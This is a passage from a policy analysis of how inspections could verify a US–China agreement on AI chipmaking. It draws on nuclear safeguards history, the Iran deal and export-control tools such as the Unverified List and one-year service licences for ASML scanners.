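Political will may also come only after a frightening event. McGuire points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear arms until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and then signed two agreements in 1963. One set up a hotline and the other banned most nuclear tests. Neither agreement gave inspectors access to the other side's territory, and the two countries did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987.

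Governments moved faster after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Baker found that this failure led them to greatly strengthen the nonproliferation system, and the model for the Additional Protocol followed in 1997. Governments already had an inspectorate and rules to improve. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a crisis helps inspection more when a system already exists. If an AI crisis came in 2030 and governments then needed six years, they would finish in 2036, after the central estimate for Chinese scanners.

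Governments can prepare for verification before a crisis. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist today, but want measures ready for when leaders act. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures jointly. That would fit the view of a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai that the value of the May 2026 summit lay in sustained dialogue and a shared understanding of bottom lines. Asia Society warns that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating advanced AI, so each would first have to decide who represents it.

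The evidence favours seeking a small agreement early, without treating 2035 or any other date as a deadline for a complete one. Friedman rejects Plan A but supports starting with limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Starting this way would put fewer tools at risk if China left the agreement, and it would allow a first inventory while vendors' records are still nearly complete. It would also give both governments time to find out whether inspecting each other is worthwhile before the offer of foreign tools loses its value.

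## Choosing the legal scope: listed items or a whole territory

Even a small early agreement has to define what inspectors may examine. Its drafters could list particular machines, such as the scanners ASML has sold to China, or cover every relevant tool and fab in the country. Nuclear inspectors moved from the narrow approach to the broad one between the 1960s and the 1990s because a state could get around each set of rules. A chip agreement could have the same gaps.

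### Inspections that follow the supplier

Under its statute, the IAEA must spread civilian nuclear technology and ensure, as far as it can, that its help doesn't serve any military purpose. Its inspections, called safeguards, therefore began by tracking where that help went. The agency approved its main safeguards rules in 1965 and extended them twice. The last version, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/66.

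Under these item-specific safeguards, inspectors come in when the IAEA has supplied something for a project, when several governments have agreed on a supply and asked the IAEA to check it, or when a state has volunteered some of its own activities. The safeguards also cover whatever the state makes with the supplied item. If a country runs its own uranium through a supplied reactor, the resulting plutonium falls under safeguards. So does plutonium from a home-built reactor that burns supplied fuel.

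If such a home-built reactor runs on mixed fuel and the safeguarded part provides less than 30 percent of the fissionable atoms, only that percentage of the new plutonium falls under safeguards. At 30 percent or more, all of the new plutonium does.

A chip agreement on this model would cover ASML's scanners and the wafers printed on them. In the fab with ten scanners from ASML and two from SMEE, all running at the same speed, ASML's share is 83 percent, so all the fab's wafers would count. If the fab then bought another 28 scanners from SMEE, ASML's share would fall to 25 percent. Inspectors could then account for only a quarter of the wafers, even though all ten ASML scanners would still be running. A fab with only Chinese tools would never come under the agreement.

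Item-specific coverage can also end, either when the agreement expires or when the state puts an equivalent amount of its own material under safeguards instead. That substitution makes sense for plutonium, because one batch can replace another. Drafters of a chip agreement wouldn't need to allow it, since every scanner has its own serial number.

The IAEA also had to extend its rules for each new kind of plant. It added large reactors to its 1961 system in 1964, reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from used fuel) in 1966, and plants that convert uranium or make fuel in 1968. A list of chipmaking tools would need similar additions as the technology changed.

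### Why the rules came to cover whole states

Item-specific safeguards suit a promise about supplied goods. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, went much further by committing states without nuclear weapons not to make any. A state could break that promise with uranium from its own mines in a reactor it had built itself, so inspecting foreign supplies was no longer enough. Baker quotes a retired diplomat who remembered the Cuban Missile Crisis as the trigger for the treaty negotiations.

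The same reasoning applies to AI chips. If China promised not to make any in secret, a hidden chip would break the promise whether it was made with a Dutch or a Chinese scanner.

Article III of the treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on their territory or under their control elsewhere. These are called comprehensive safeguards, and the IAEA set out a standard agreement for them in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

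The non-nuclear-weapon states received several things in return:

- Article IV confirmed their right to civilian nuclear energy and promised them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.
- Article V promised them cheap access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some people then expected to be useful for engineering.
- In Article VI, all parties, including the nuclear powers, undertook to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

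The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also used suppliers' leverage. Its members may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Trade in technology could begin at once, but the treaty set no deadline for its promise on disarmament. A state that opened its chip industry to inspection in exchange for the other side's future restraint would have good reason to ask for firmer terms.

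The IAEA's standard agreement exempts military uses of nuclear material other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. The state must tell the IAEA how much material it is withdrawing, but the IAEA can't veto the activity or see classified information about it. If a chip agreement copied this exemption, a state could remove a fab from inspection by declaring it military. Armed forces can use the same AI chips as companies, so the exemption could easily defeat the agreement.

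The other clause is worth copying because it suspends a state's older item-specific agreements, without cancelling them, while a comprehensive agreement is in force. A state can leave the NPT with three months' notice, which also ends its comprehensive agreement, and the older agreements then apply again. China could similarly authorise ASML to report on its machines under a separate agreement, which would apply again if the broader one collapsed. China could still refuse to honour it, but would have to break a second commitment to do so.

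### What comprehensive safeguards missed

A comprehensive agreement legally covers all peaceful nuclear material, but inspectors worked from what the state had declared. To check a state's initial report, they could visit any place where the report or related inspections indicated nuclear material. Once the IAEA and the state had agreed on strategic points, inspectors on routine inspections could go only to those points.

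The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it found the state's information inadequate. But it had to consult the state first, and it could visit additional places only if the state agreed. Disputes could go to the agency's board or to arbitration. Each side had 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two had another 30 to choose a third, so a reluctant state could delay the tribunal by two months. In urgent cases the board could demand action immediately, but its member governments would then have to confront the state openly, perhaps on weak evidence.

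Another gap was that a state didn't have to report a factory making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, as long as the factory held no nuclear material. Such a factory is the closest nuclear counterpart to SMEE.

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors visited its declared sites while it worked on a secret weapons programme. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. More accurate measurements at the declared sites wouldn't have exposed it, because a declaration can be correct and still be incomplete. Iraq and later events in North Korea led the IAEA to conclude that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities.

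The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could make some improvements to its safeguards under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others, which its board approved only in May 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) treats 1991 to 1996 as the preparatory years. A chip agreement that at first covered only declared fabs could take as long to widen.

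### What the Additional Protocol added

States that accept the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) must declare much more than nuclear material. Within 180 days they describe every building on their nuclear sites, their government-backed nuclear research, even if it uses no nuclear material, and their plans for the next ten years. They update these declarations every May.

States also have to declare factories. An annex lists 15 activities, including assembling centrifuges and making their rotor tubes, and the state must describe the scale of operations at each location. Reports on exported equipment are more detailed. Every three months, the exporting state reports what it has sold, how much, and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm this.

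Wider declarations help because a state that lies has to keep more statements consistent. Baker gives an example from Syria, which the IAEA suspected of building a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed.

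The Protocol's access rules depend on the place:

| Place | When inspectors may go there | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | Selectively, to check that nothing is undeclared; with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site | Look around, take samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| A declared equipment factory | To resolve a question or inconsistency; 24 hours' notice | Look around, take samples, examine production and shipping records |
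| Any other place the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency; 24 hours' notice | Take environmental samples first, and look around only if the results don't settle the matter |

A state can request managed access to protect commercial secrets, but this must not prevent inspectors from resolving the question. The state has more room to resist access outside nuclear sites. If it is "unable" to provide access to an equipment factory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. For places the IAEA names, it may offer a neighbouring location instead.

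Baker describes this as a right to inspect nearly any location in a state's territory. The IAEA can name nearly any location, but the right is weaker than that description suggests because it begins with taking samples. It still improves greatly on special inspections, since the IAEA no longer has to negotiate each visit from the beginning.

### The same steps applied to chips

Each nuclear text has a rough equivalent for chipmaking.

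| Legal model | What it would cover in chipmaking | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/66 | ASML's scanners and the wafers printed on them | A fab with only Chinese tools |
| INFCIRC/153 | All relevant tools in the country, but with routine visits only to declared fabs | A secret fab, and the toolmakers |
| Additional Protocol | Also toolmakers, and other places where inspectors have a question | A secret site that gives inspectors no reason to ask |

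Nuclear inspectors count material, and the Additional Protocol mostly requires descriptions of equipment. Under a chip agreement, inspectors need to count the equipment itself, so the drafters couldn't simply replace "uranium" with "scanner" in these texts. They should treat scanners as INFCIRC/153 treats nuclear material, with an initial inventory, reports of every change and routine checks.

Without that change, the IAEA's rules wouldn't cover the most important transaction, a sale within China. A state reports individual pieces of equipment only when they cross a border. If SMEE sold a scanner to SMIC, China would have to describe the scale of SMEE's operations, but it wouldn't have to report the sale. Inspectors therefore couldn't tell from the declarations where the machines had gone. The Protocol also forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". That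 limit makes sense for a supplement to regular nuclear accounting, but it would stop inspectors from checking a tool registry machine by machine.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear inspectors build on material accounting. For each part of a plant, they calculate the material unaccounted for,

MUF = B + I − D − E,

where B is the stock at the start of the period, I and D are the recorded increases and decreases, and E is the stock they find at the end. Measurements of powders and liquids are never exact, so a small MUF may mean nothing. The IAEA therefore states it together with its limits of accuracy.

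Scanners are easier to account for. If a fab starts the year with 12, buys 3 and sells 1, inspectors should find 14. If they find 13, measurement error can't explain the missing scanner.

The same difficulty arises with wafers. Suppose a fab starts 100,000 wafers a year and inspectors can account for finished, scrapped and unfinished ones to within 2 percent. The uncertainty is 2,000 wafers, or 40,000 AI chips at 20 per wafer, which is four times the smallest violation in Baker's example. An exact count of the scanners limits how many wafers the fab could have printed, but it doesn't show which chips were on them.

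Civilian use is also harder to separate from prohibited use. Nuclear fuel for most power stations is much less enriched than uranium for weapons, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same immersion scanner can print car chips and parts of AI processors, so inspectors would have to look at the product. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for halting superintelligence, describes this as feasible in its notes on a draft treaty. Today's AI chips stand out because they have a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly, and special circuits for multiplying matrices. The notes include the caveat that designs will change. Manufacturers also add HBM after printing the processor, so it doesn't help an inspector looking at an unfinished wafer.

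#### Nothing to sample

Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. An inspector can wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which may find particles that the state's declaration doesn't explain.

A fab has no known equivalent. It uses special chemicals and a lot of electricity whether or not the chips it makes are permitted. If a chip agreement copied the Additional Protocol's rule for places outside declared sites, inspectors at a suspected fab would have to take samples and wait for the results before they could look around, and they would learn little from those results.

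An inspector can recognise a lithography scanner by sight, without a laboratory, so the drafters should allow inspectors to enter and look immediately. With 24 hours' notice, a fab probably couldn't dismantle and remove a scanner without leaving traces, but it could stop printing AI chips and load the masks for something else. Short-notice visits would therefore reveal more about hidden machines than about hidden production.

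The lack of samples also makes it harder to decide where to look. Satellite images can reveal a large new building, but they may not show whether it makes AI chips, older chips or solar cells. A chip inspectorate would depend more than the IAEA does on purchase records, informants and inconsistencies in the state's declarations.

#### Both sides would have to accept inspection

The NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The United States and China both count as nuclear-weapon states because each exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The IAEA's board wanted states with comprehensive agreements to adopt every measure in the Additional Protocol, but it let the nuclear-weapon states choose which ones to accept.

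Britain's choices show how much this can leave out. In a protocol published by the UK Government (2024), Britain agrees to report equipment manufacture only where it is linked to nuclear fuel operations in a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it does not have to report purely domestic manufacturing. If the United States and China gave each other the same exemption, each could omit the tools it made for its own fabs, the ones the other most wants to know about.

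The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for mutual inspection. Under several of them, each side reported the types and locations of all its treaty-limited weapons, and the other side checked the reports with satellites and a quota of visits. The treaties limited weapons by category, regardless of who built them. A chip agreement could define the tools it covers in the same way, regardless of who made them.

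Those treaties required much less access than the Additional Protocol. They covered military equipment at a limited number of bases and factories, while an agreement on chips would cover a large commercial industry. States without nuclear weapons have accepted very broad inspection, and rivals have accepted narrower inspection of each other, but nuclear history has no example of two great powers opening a whole civilian industry to each other. That doesn't rule out such an agreement, but it is a reason to expect harder negotiations than either precedent suggests.

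### What existing drafts of AI agreements cover

Most proposals for AI agreements start with chips and data centres. Baker's sketch includes chipmaking machines in the declarations, while Scher and Thiergart focus on how governments could check data centres. The most complete draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

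A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. No one could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025).

For existing chips, this draft is close to a whole-territory approach. Governments would find them through compulsory reporting, supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. For new chips, the draft relies on the small number of companies that can make them.

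The notes from If Anyone Builds It suggest that production monitoring under Article VI of a closely related draft treaty start with factories that make HBM or the main processor, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Governments would also monitor key inputs such as EUV scanners. This approach relies on how concentrated production is today. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most of them.

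This would work well for Taiwan but much less well for China. A register limited to EUV would list China's prototype but none of the immersion scanners in SMIC's production lines. The notes give EUV only as an example, so a negotiator could add immersion scanners. But the concentration will decline as China makes more of its own tools.

The notes are right to treat machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from each other, but not the equipment to make them. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country could join the treaty, use imported tools to build a chip industry, and then leave. That caution is hard to reconcile with a bargain in which China receives scanners in return for inspections, unless the scanners are delivered gradually.

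The notes suggest banning new AI chips altogether if monitoring proves impossible. Inspectors would still have to confirm on site that fabs had closed or were making other chips, so even a complete ban would need a rule on which fabs to inspect.

### Tools, fabs or both

The drafters can define the scope by tools, by fabs or by both. A list of tools would cover every scanner of a given capability, whoever made it and wherever it is. This would be the least intrusive option, because inspectors could count the machines without studying what the fab does with them. A scope defined by fabs would cover every fab above a certain size and everything in it. The next table compares what a state would have to declare under each option.

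| Situation | List of tools | Fabs above a certain size | Both, and toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese scanner in a large fab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An imported scanner still in its crate | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI chips that a large fab prints beyond its declared output | No | Yes | Yes |
| A production line split among several small sites | Only the listed tools | No | Only the listed tools |
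| A new kind of machine that does a scanner's work | No, until the list changes | Yes, if it is in a large fab | Yes, if it is in a large fab |
| A finished scanner waiting at SMEE's factory | Yes | No | Yes |

The size limit for fabs is a difficult choice. Suppose the agreement tolerates at most M undeclared chips a year, each wafer yields y chips, and k fabs are small enough to escape inspection. Each of these fabs can then make no more than

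W = M / (12 × k × y)

wafers a month. With M = 10,000, y = 20 and a single exempt fab, W is about 42. With ten exempt fabs it is about 4. The fab in the earlier example had a capacity of 12,000, so a limit this low would exempt only research laboratories. Under MIRI's limit, a single wafer with 20 chips as powerful as an H100 would already be too much.

Size is therefore a poor way to decide which commercial fabs to leave out. Capability works better, because a fab without scanners, etchers and deposition tools good enough for AI chips can't make them, however large it is. But many fabs that make chips for cars and household electronics use the NXT:1980i, a scanner that can print 7-nanometre chips. An agreement that exempted these fabs because of what they make now would leave some of the most important machines unmonitored.

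Even if an agreement covers all these fabs, inspectors need not spend the same time at each. The IAEA's standard agreement limits routine inspection by type of plant. The limit for a reactor is a sixth of a person-year of inspection each year, while the ceiling for larger plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium is at least one and a half person-years. At one and a half person-years per fab, a chip agreement covering 40 fabs would need 60 person-years of inspection annually. It would need less if inspectors only counted scanners and occasionally checked products at ordinary fabs, and kept longer visits for fabs that make AI chips.

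The combined option is the only one that covers both stored machines and excess production, but it can be introduced in stages. An early agreement could start with a list of the most capable scanners, wherever they are, and include SMEE and Aishengna from the first day, then add routine inspection of output later. The right to visit a suspected site should be in the first text, even if inspectors seldom use it, because the IAEA had to wait until 1997 to get wider access.

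A short initial list must also be easy to extend. The IAEA's board can change the equipment lists in the Additional Protocol on the advice of an expert group, and the change takes effect four months later without a new treaty. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. If the council had to agree unanimously on every new entry, either country could keep a tool it had just invented off the list. Defining tools by what they can do could avoid some of these disputes. A rule covering any machine that can print patterns below a stated size, at more than a stated number of wafers an hour, would apply to a new Chinese scanner as soon as it met both conditions.

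## Trading export-control relief for inspectors' access

Even once negotiators know which fabs and tools an agreement should cover, China needs a reason to let inspectors in. The United States and its allies could offer to relax export controls in return. They could sell AI chips, new tools or spare parts, allow foreign engineers to service existing machines, or take Chinese companies off the Entity List, which names organisations that American exporters can't ship controlled goods to without a special licence. China could offer declarations, visits and continuous monitoring, with cameras or sensors that stay in place between visits.

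### What each side could take back

If China broke the agreement, it would keep more of some offers than of others.

| Offer | What China keeps after a breach | What the other side can still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Every delivered chip, useful for a few years | Refuse further sales |
| New scanners | The machines and their output | Refuse further sales and stop servicing |
| Spare parts | Whatever the fab has in stock | Stop shipments |
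| Servicing | Machines in the condition the last engineer left them | Let the service licence lapse |
| Removal from the Entity List | Goods bought while off the list | Put the company back |

A new scanner is the riskiest offer because one NXT:1980i may support production of more than 100,000 AI chips a year for as long as it runs. Servicing existing scanners is the safest because it adds no machines and China loses the benefit if the servicing stops.

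Removing a company from the Entity List is harder than putting it back on. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decide together which companies to list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), they add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A single department could therefore block a removal that American negotiators had promised to Beijing.

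China's concessions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. China can send inspectors home or switch off a camera, but it can't take back the location of a fab once it has told Washington, so a full national declaration is its riskiest concession. A sensible order would start with a partial declaration in exchange for servicing, and leave new scanners and the full declaration until both sides had kept their smaller promises for some time.

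### End-use checks and the Unverified List

American officials already make limited inspections in China. In an end-use check, they visit a company that buys American goods to confirm that it is genuine and uses the goods as it said it would. The US Department of Commerce's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that they may visit before the US grants a licence or after the goods arrive. A check can fail if officials can't find the company at its stated address, if the company can't show them the goods, or if its government won't schedule the visit.

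In China the government was the main obstacle. Axelrod (2023), in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, told Congress that Beijing had not allowed a single check for more than two years before October 2022. Matthew Axelrod was then in charge of export enforcement at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 7 October 2022 he set two deadlines:

1. If a government hasn't allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters then lose the use of licence exceptions for that company and need a signed statement from it before they ship goods that require no licence.
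2. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS may start moving the company to the Entity List.

On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added 31 Chinese entities to the Unverified List, including the memory maker YMTC and a unit of the toolmaker Naura. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

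China began to schedule checks. On 16 December BIS removed 26 Chinese names from the Unverified List, 11 of which it had added in October (Federal Register, *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List*, 2022). It moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List; their government had continued to prevent checks. BIS removed another 27 Chinese names in August 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List*, 2023) and four more that December. It completed over 130 checks in China in fiscal year 2023, its highest number ever.

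Axelrod credits the new policy. The end of China's coronavirus lockdowns is another possible explanation, since The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement from then. But China only began to lift its strictest pandemic rules in December 2022, so many of the checks that led to that month's removals probably took place earlier, which supports Axelrod's explanation. However, BIS cleared nine Chinese names on the day it announced the policy, so some cooperation may have preceded it.

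China publicly welcomed the removals of August 2023. Its Commerce Ministry called them good for normal trade and in both sides' interests, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023). A Foreign Ministry spokesman said they showed that the two countries could resolve specific concerns through communication based on mutual respect, as China Daily's *27 Chinese entities off US list, biz to grow* reported. Chinese officials may therefore find it easier to accept a deal if they can present the visits as ordinary cooperation between trade ministries. But these statements concerned a few dozen companies, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond to a request for national inspections.

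The case of SMEE, the Chinese toolmaker that matters most to a chip agreement, would worry a Chinese negotiator. In December 2022, BIS removed the lithography company and 25 others from its Unverified List because it had been able to verify them. On the same day, BIS put SMEE on the Entity List, a heavier penalty, for reasons it said were unrelated to the prevention of a check. It also added YMTC to the Entity List. This was legal, since the rule that cleared the 26 names expressly allowed later restrictions, and it has a certain logic, because an honest company can still work for a military customer. But a larger trade would have to state what relief a company gets for passing an inspection and how long that relief lasts.

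The checks also covered only American goods held by one buyer at a time, and officials had no right to count the Chinese machines next to those goods.

### Validated end-users

Another American programme required on-site reviews from the start. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) created "validated end-user" status for trusted companies in China. Suppliers could ship specified goods to these companies for civilian use without applying for a licence each time. In return, the companies had to keep records, use the goods only for authorised purposes and agree to on-site reviews by American officials, according to a copy of the regulation published by CustomsMobile.

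AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching tools, once had validated end-user status, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* shows. It would have had to accept reviews by American officials in exchange for easier access to American goods, a small version of the trade discussed here. AMEC couldn't overrule its government, though, so the reviews depended on Beijing's willingness to let the officials in.

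The United States has already withdrawn export-control relief from two South Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK hynix. Washington exempted their Chinese fabs from its chipmaking tool controls in October 2022, and a year later it extended the exemption by expanding their validated end-user status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 2 September, removed the fabs from the programme effective 31 December, 120 days later. BIS called the programme a loophole, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025), an objection that applies regardless of the fabs' own records. If Washington can withdraw relief from an allied country's companies after a change of policy, China has reason to ask for stronger guarantees.

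### What Iran received and lost

The largest trade of economic relief for inspections was Iran's July 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Baker groups it with agreements that were not formal treaties. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and to keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to let the IAEA monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years. This monitoring of production went beyond the Protocol and is the closest nuclear precedent for inspecting a toolmaker such as SMEE.

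Iran had to act before it received most of the relief. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and the main nuclear sanctions of the United Nations, the European Union and the United States ended or were suspended that day. The deal also set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes about access. If inspectors asked to see a suspicious site, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on a solution. A joint commission of the parties then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it.

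The best-known part of the deal was snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. A party that believed Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could block the sanctions' return. The sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed before they returned, which gave companies investing in Iran some protection.

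On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. He could restore American sanctions without using snapback, and he did so in two steps that August and November. Many European companies then left Iran to protect their American business, even though their governments still supported the deal. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

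When the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, most of the Security Council said Washington had given up that right by leaving the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. By then inspectors had lacked their wider access for more than four years.

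Snapback protected the countries that had lifted sanctions in case Iran cheated, but Iran had no comparable protection against an American president who stopped delivering relief. It could only reduce its own compliance, which also made the inspections less useful to the Europeans who had kept their side of the deal. China would probably want a matching right, such as the right to suspend visits if Washington withheld relief when inspectors had not found a violation. It would also have good reason to prefer small, frequent amounts of relief to a promise of large benefits later.

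Negotiators could copy snapback's default, under which relief ends unless somebody acts to continue it. A licence with an expiry date works the same way. Negotiators couldn't copy snapback itself, because there are no UN sanctions on Chinese chipmaking to restore.

### A schedule built on service licences

The United States and the Netherlands could allow ASML to service a scanner in China only under a one-year licence, renewed only after inspectors had visited the fab. Each licence would list the scanner's serial number and address, so a fab would have to declare a scanner to get official service for it. The schedule below is an illustration.

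| Time | China's step | The allies' step |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Declares the scanners at a few fabs | Issue one-year service licences for those scanners |
| Months 9–11 | Lets inspectors count the scanners and compare serial numbers | Report any discrepancy and allow 30 days for an explanation |
| Month 12 | Keeps the fabs open to follow-up visits | Renew the licences if the count agrees |
| Year 2 | Declares the remaining fabs and the toolmakers, and allows visits | Extend service and deliver parts in three-month lots |
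| Year 3 onwards | Accepts continuous monitoring and visits to suspected sites | Consider company removals from the Entity List, then small batches of new tools |

The licences should also depend on whether the owner of the ASML machines discloses its Chinese-made scanners. SMEE's scanners don't need ASML's engineers, so inspectors would learn little that ASML doesn't already know from a rule that covered only serviced machines. The allies could instead refuse to service any of a company's scanners if it hides Chinese-made ones. A company with ten ASML scanners would then risk losing service for all ten if it hid two SMEE scanners. This condition gives servicing its main value in an agreement, because companies that rely on foreign machines would have a reason to disclose their domestic ones.

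In the first stage, the allies could stagger the licences' expiry dates. If they eventually covered all 343 scanners in the public count, about 29 licences would come up for renewal each month. Inspectors would have a steady workload, and officials would have regular chances to respond to a problem at one company without ending the whole agreement.

Servicing counts as relief only if China would otherwise lose it. ASML can still service many of its scanners in China today, so the allies would first need the power to block it, which the MATCH Act could give Washington. According to IO+, the Dutch government rejects that bill but prefers targeted, case-by-case licensing to blanket restrictions. Annual licences would fit that preference better than a ban. ASML would probably prefer them too, since its finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

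#### How quickly a breach would hurt

The schedule's weakness is the delay between a breach and its consequences. IO+ estimates that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months but gives no source, and its wording allows for an earlier decline. If the estimate is right, a fab could refuse an inspection, lose its licence and still work almost normally for a year or more.

A secret breach would go unpunished for longer. If a company moved a scanner to an undeclared site the day after an inspection, inspectors might not notice until the next one, 12 months later. Yields at its other fabs would take another 12 to 18 months to fall, so the company wouldn't feel the loss of service until 24 to 30 months after the breach. By then, at 100,000 chips a year, the hidden scanner could have supported the production of 200,000 to 250,000 AI chips, at least twice the top of Baker's range for a serious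 violation (10,000 to 100,000).

The loss would also begin gradually. Suppose yields stay normal for L months after the last service and then fall by a fraction d of their normal level each month. After t months, the total loss, measured in months of normal output, is

C = ½ × d × (t − L)², for t greater than L.

If d is 2 percent, an illustrative figure, and L is 12, the fab loses about 1.4 months of output in the first two years, or 6 percent. If L is 18, it loses less than 0.4 months, or 1.5 percent. After three years, the total loss reaches 5.8 months if L is 12 and 3.2 months if L is 18. The threat is therefore much stronger for a company that plans to use its scanners for many years than for a government that wants many chips quickly. It would weaken further if Chinese technicians learned to maintain the machines.

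More frequent inspections would shorten only part of the delay. With visits every three months, the company in the example would feel the loss after 15 to 21 months. By then, the hidden scanner could have supported 125,000 to 175,000 chips, which is still above Baker's range.

If fabs held only three months' supply of parts that wear out, and ASML delivered more only while the licence was valid, some machines might stop soon after a breach. Fabs could strip parts from one scanner to repair another, however. China would also expect this and want larger stocks, so the size of the permitted stock would be a serious point of negotiation.

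At a late stage, withholding new scanners could penalize a breach faster than ending servicing would. If China had paid for ten machines that ASML was about to ship and then broke the agreement, it would lose the shipment immediately. But China would keep any machines already delivered, so the allies should increase the value of each delivery only as inspectors gain access. Even then, the allies would need other responses to a rapid breakout, because the loss of servicing would come too late to stop one.

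### Whether relief would strengthen a rival

The main American objection is that relief would help China build the AI industry that the agreement is supposed to restrain. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, moving from presuming that it would refuse licences for China to considering each case. Tang and Tran cite estimates that China could buy just under a million of the chips under the new policy, more than twice as many as the comparable chips its own fabs were expected to make that year. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization".

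The H200 policy already grants relief in exchange for conditions, but inspections are not among them. Sellers have to document who will use the chips, restrict their resale and prevent unauthorised remote use. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. Tang and Tran expect these conditions to be hard to audit once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them or hide behind shell companies. It would be better to ask for physical access before the chips arrive, since the buyer has less reason to grant it afterwards.

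The objection is weaker against servicing, at least today, because many Chinese fabs already get the maintenance they would receive. It becomes stronger if a ban has taken effect and output has begun to fall, since a service licence would then restore production. Opponents who believe a ban would greatly reduce China's output would see the licence as a large concession. They would have to weigh that output against what inspectors could learn, and against the chance that a ban would push Chinese companies to service the machines themselves.

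Most published proposals that link trade to verification concern chips, and the draft treaty notes from If Anyone Builds It are stricter about chipmaking equipment. Offering to service existing scanners would fit that stricter approach better than offering new ones.

### Whether Washington could deliver

Congress could stop a president from giving China what American negotiators had promised. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block each licence to export advanced AI chips to a foreign adversary. It would also forbid licences for chips more powerful than the H200, according to Esposito and Sergi. Another bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would freeze existing chip restrictions for 30 months. If either became law, China might open a fab to inspectors and then have Congress block the export-control relief it was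 promised.

Esposito and Sergi add that frequent reversals in American policy, such as the repeated changes on the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, have made the United States a less credible supplier. A trade would be more credible if Congress approved its terms in advance, including a rule that officials must renew a service licence after a successful inspection unless they publish a specific reason for refusing. That would limit the president's freedom to bargain, but China would have a better idea of what it would get in return.

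### Whether China would want the offer
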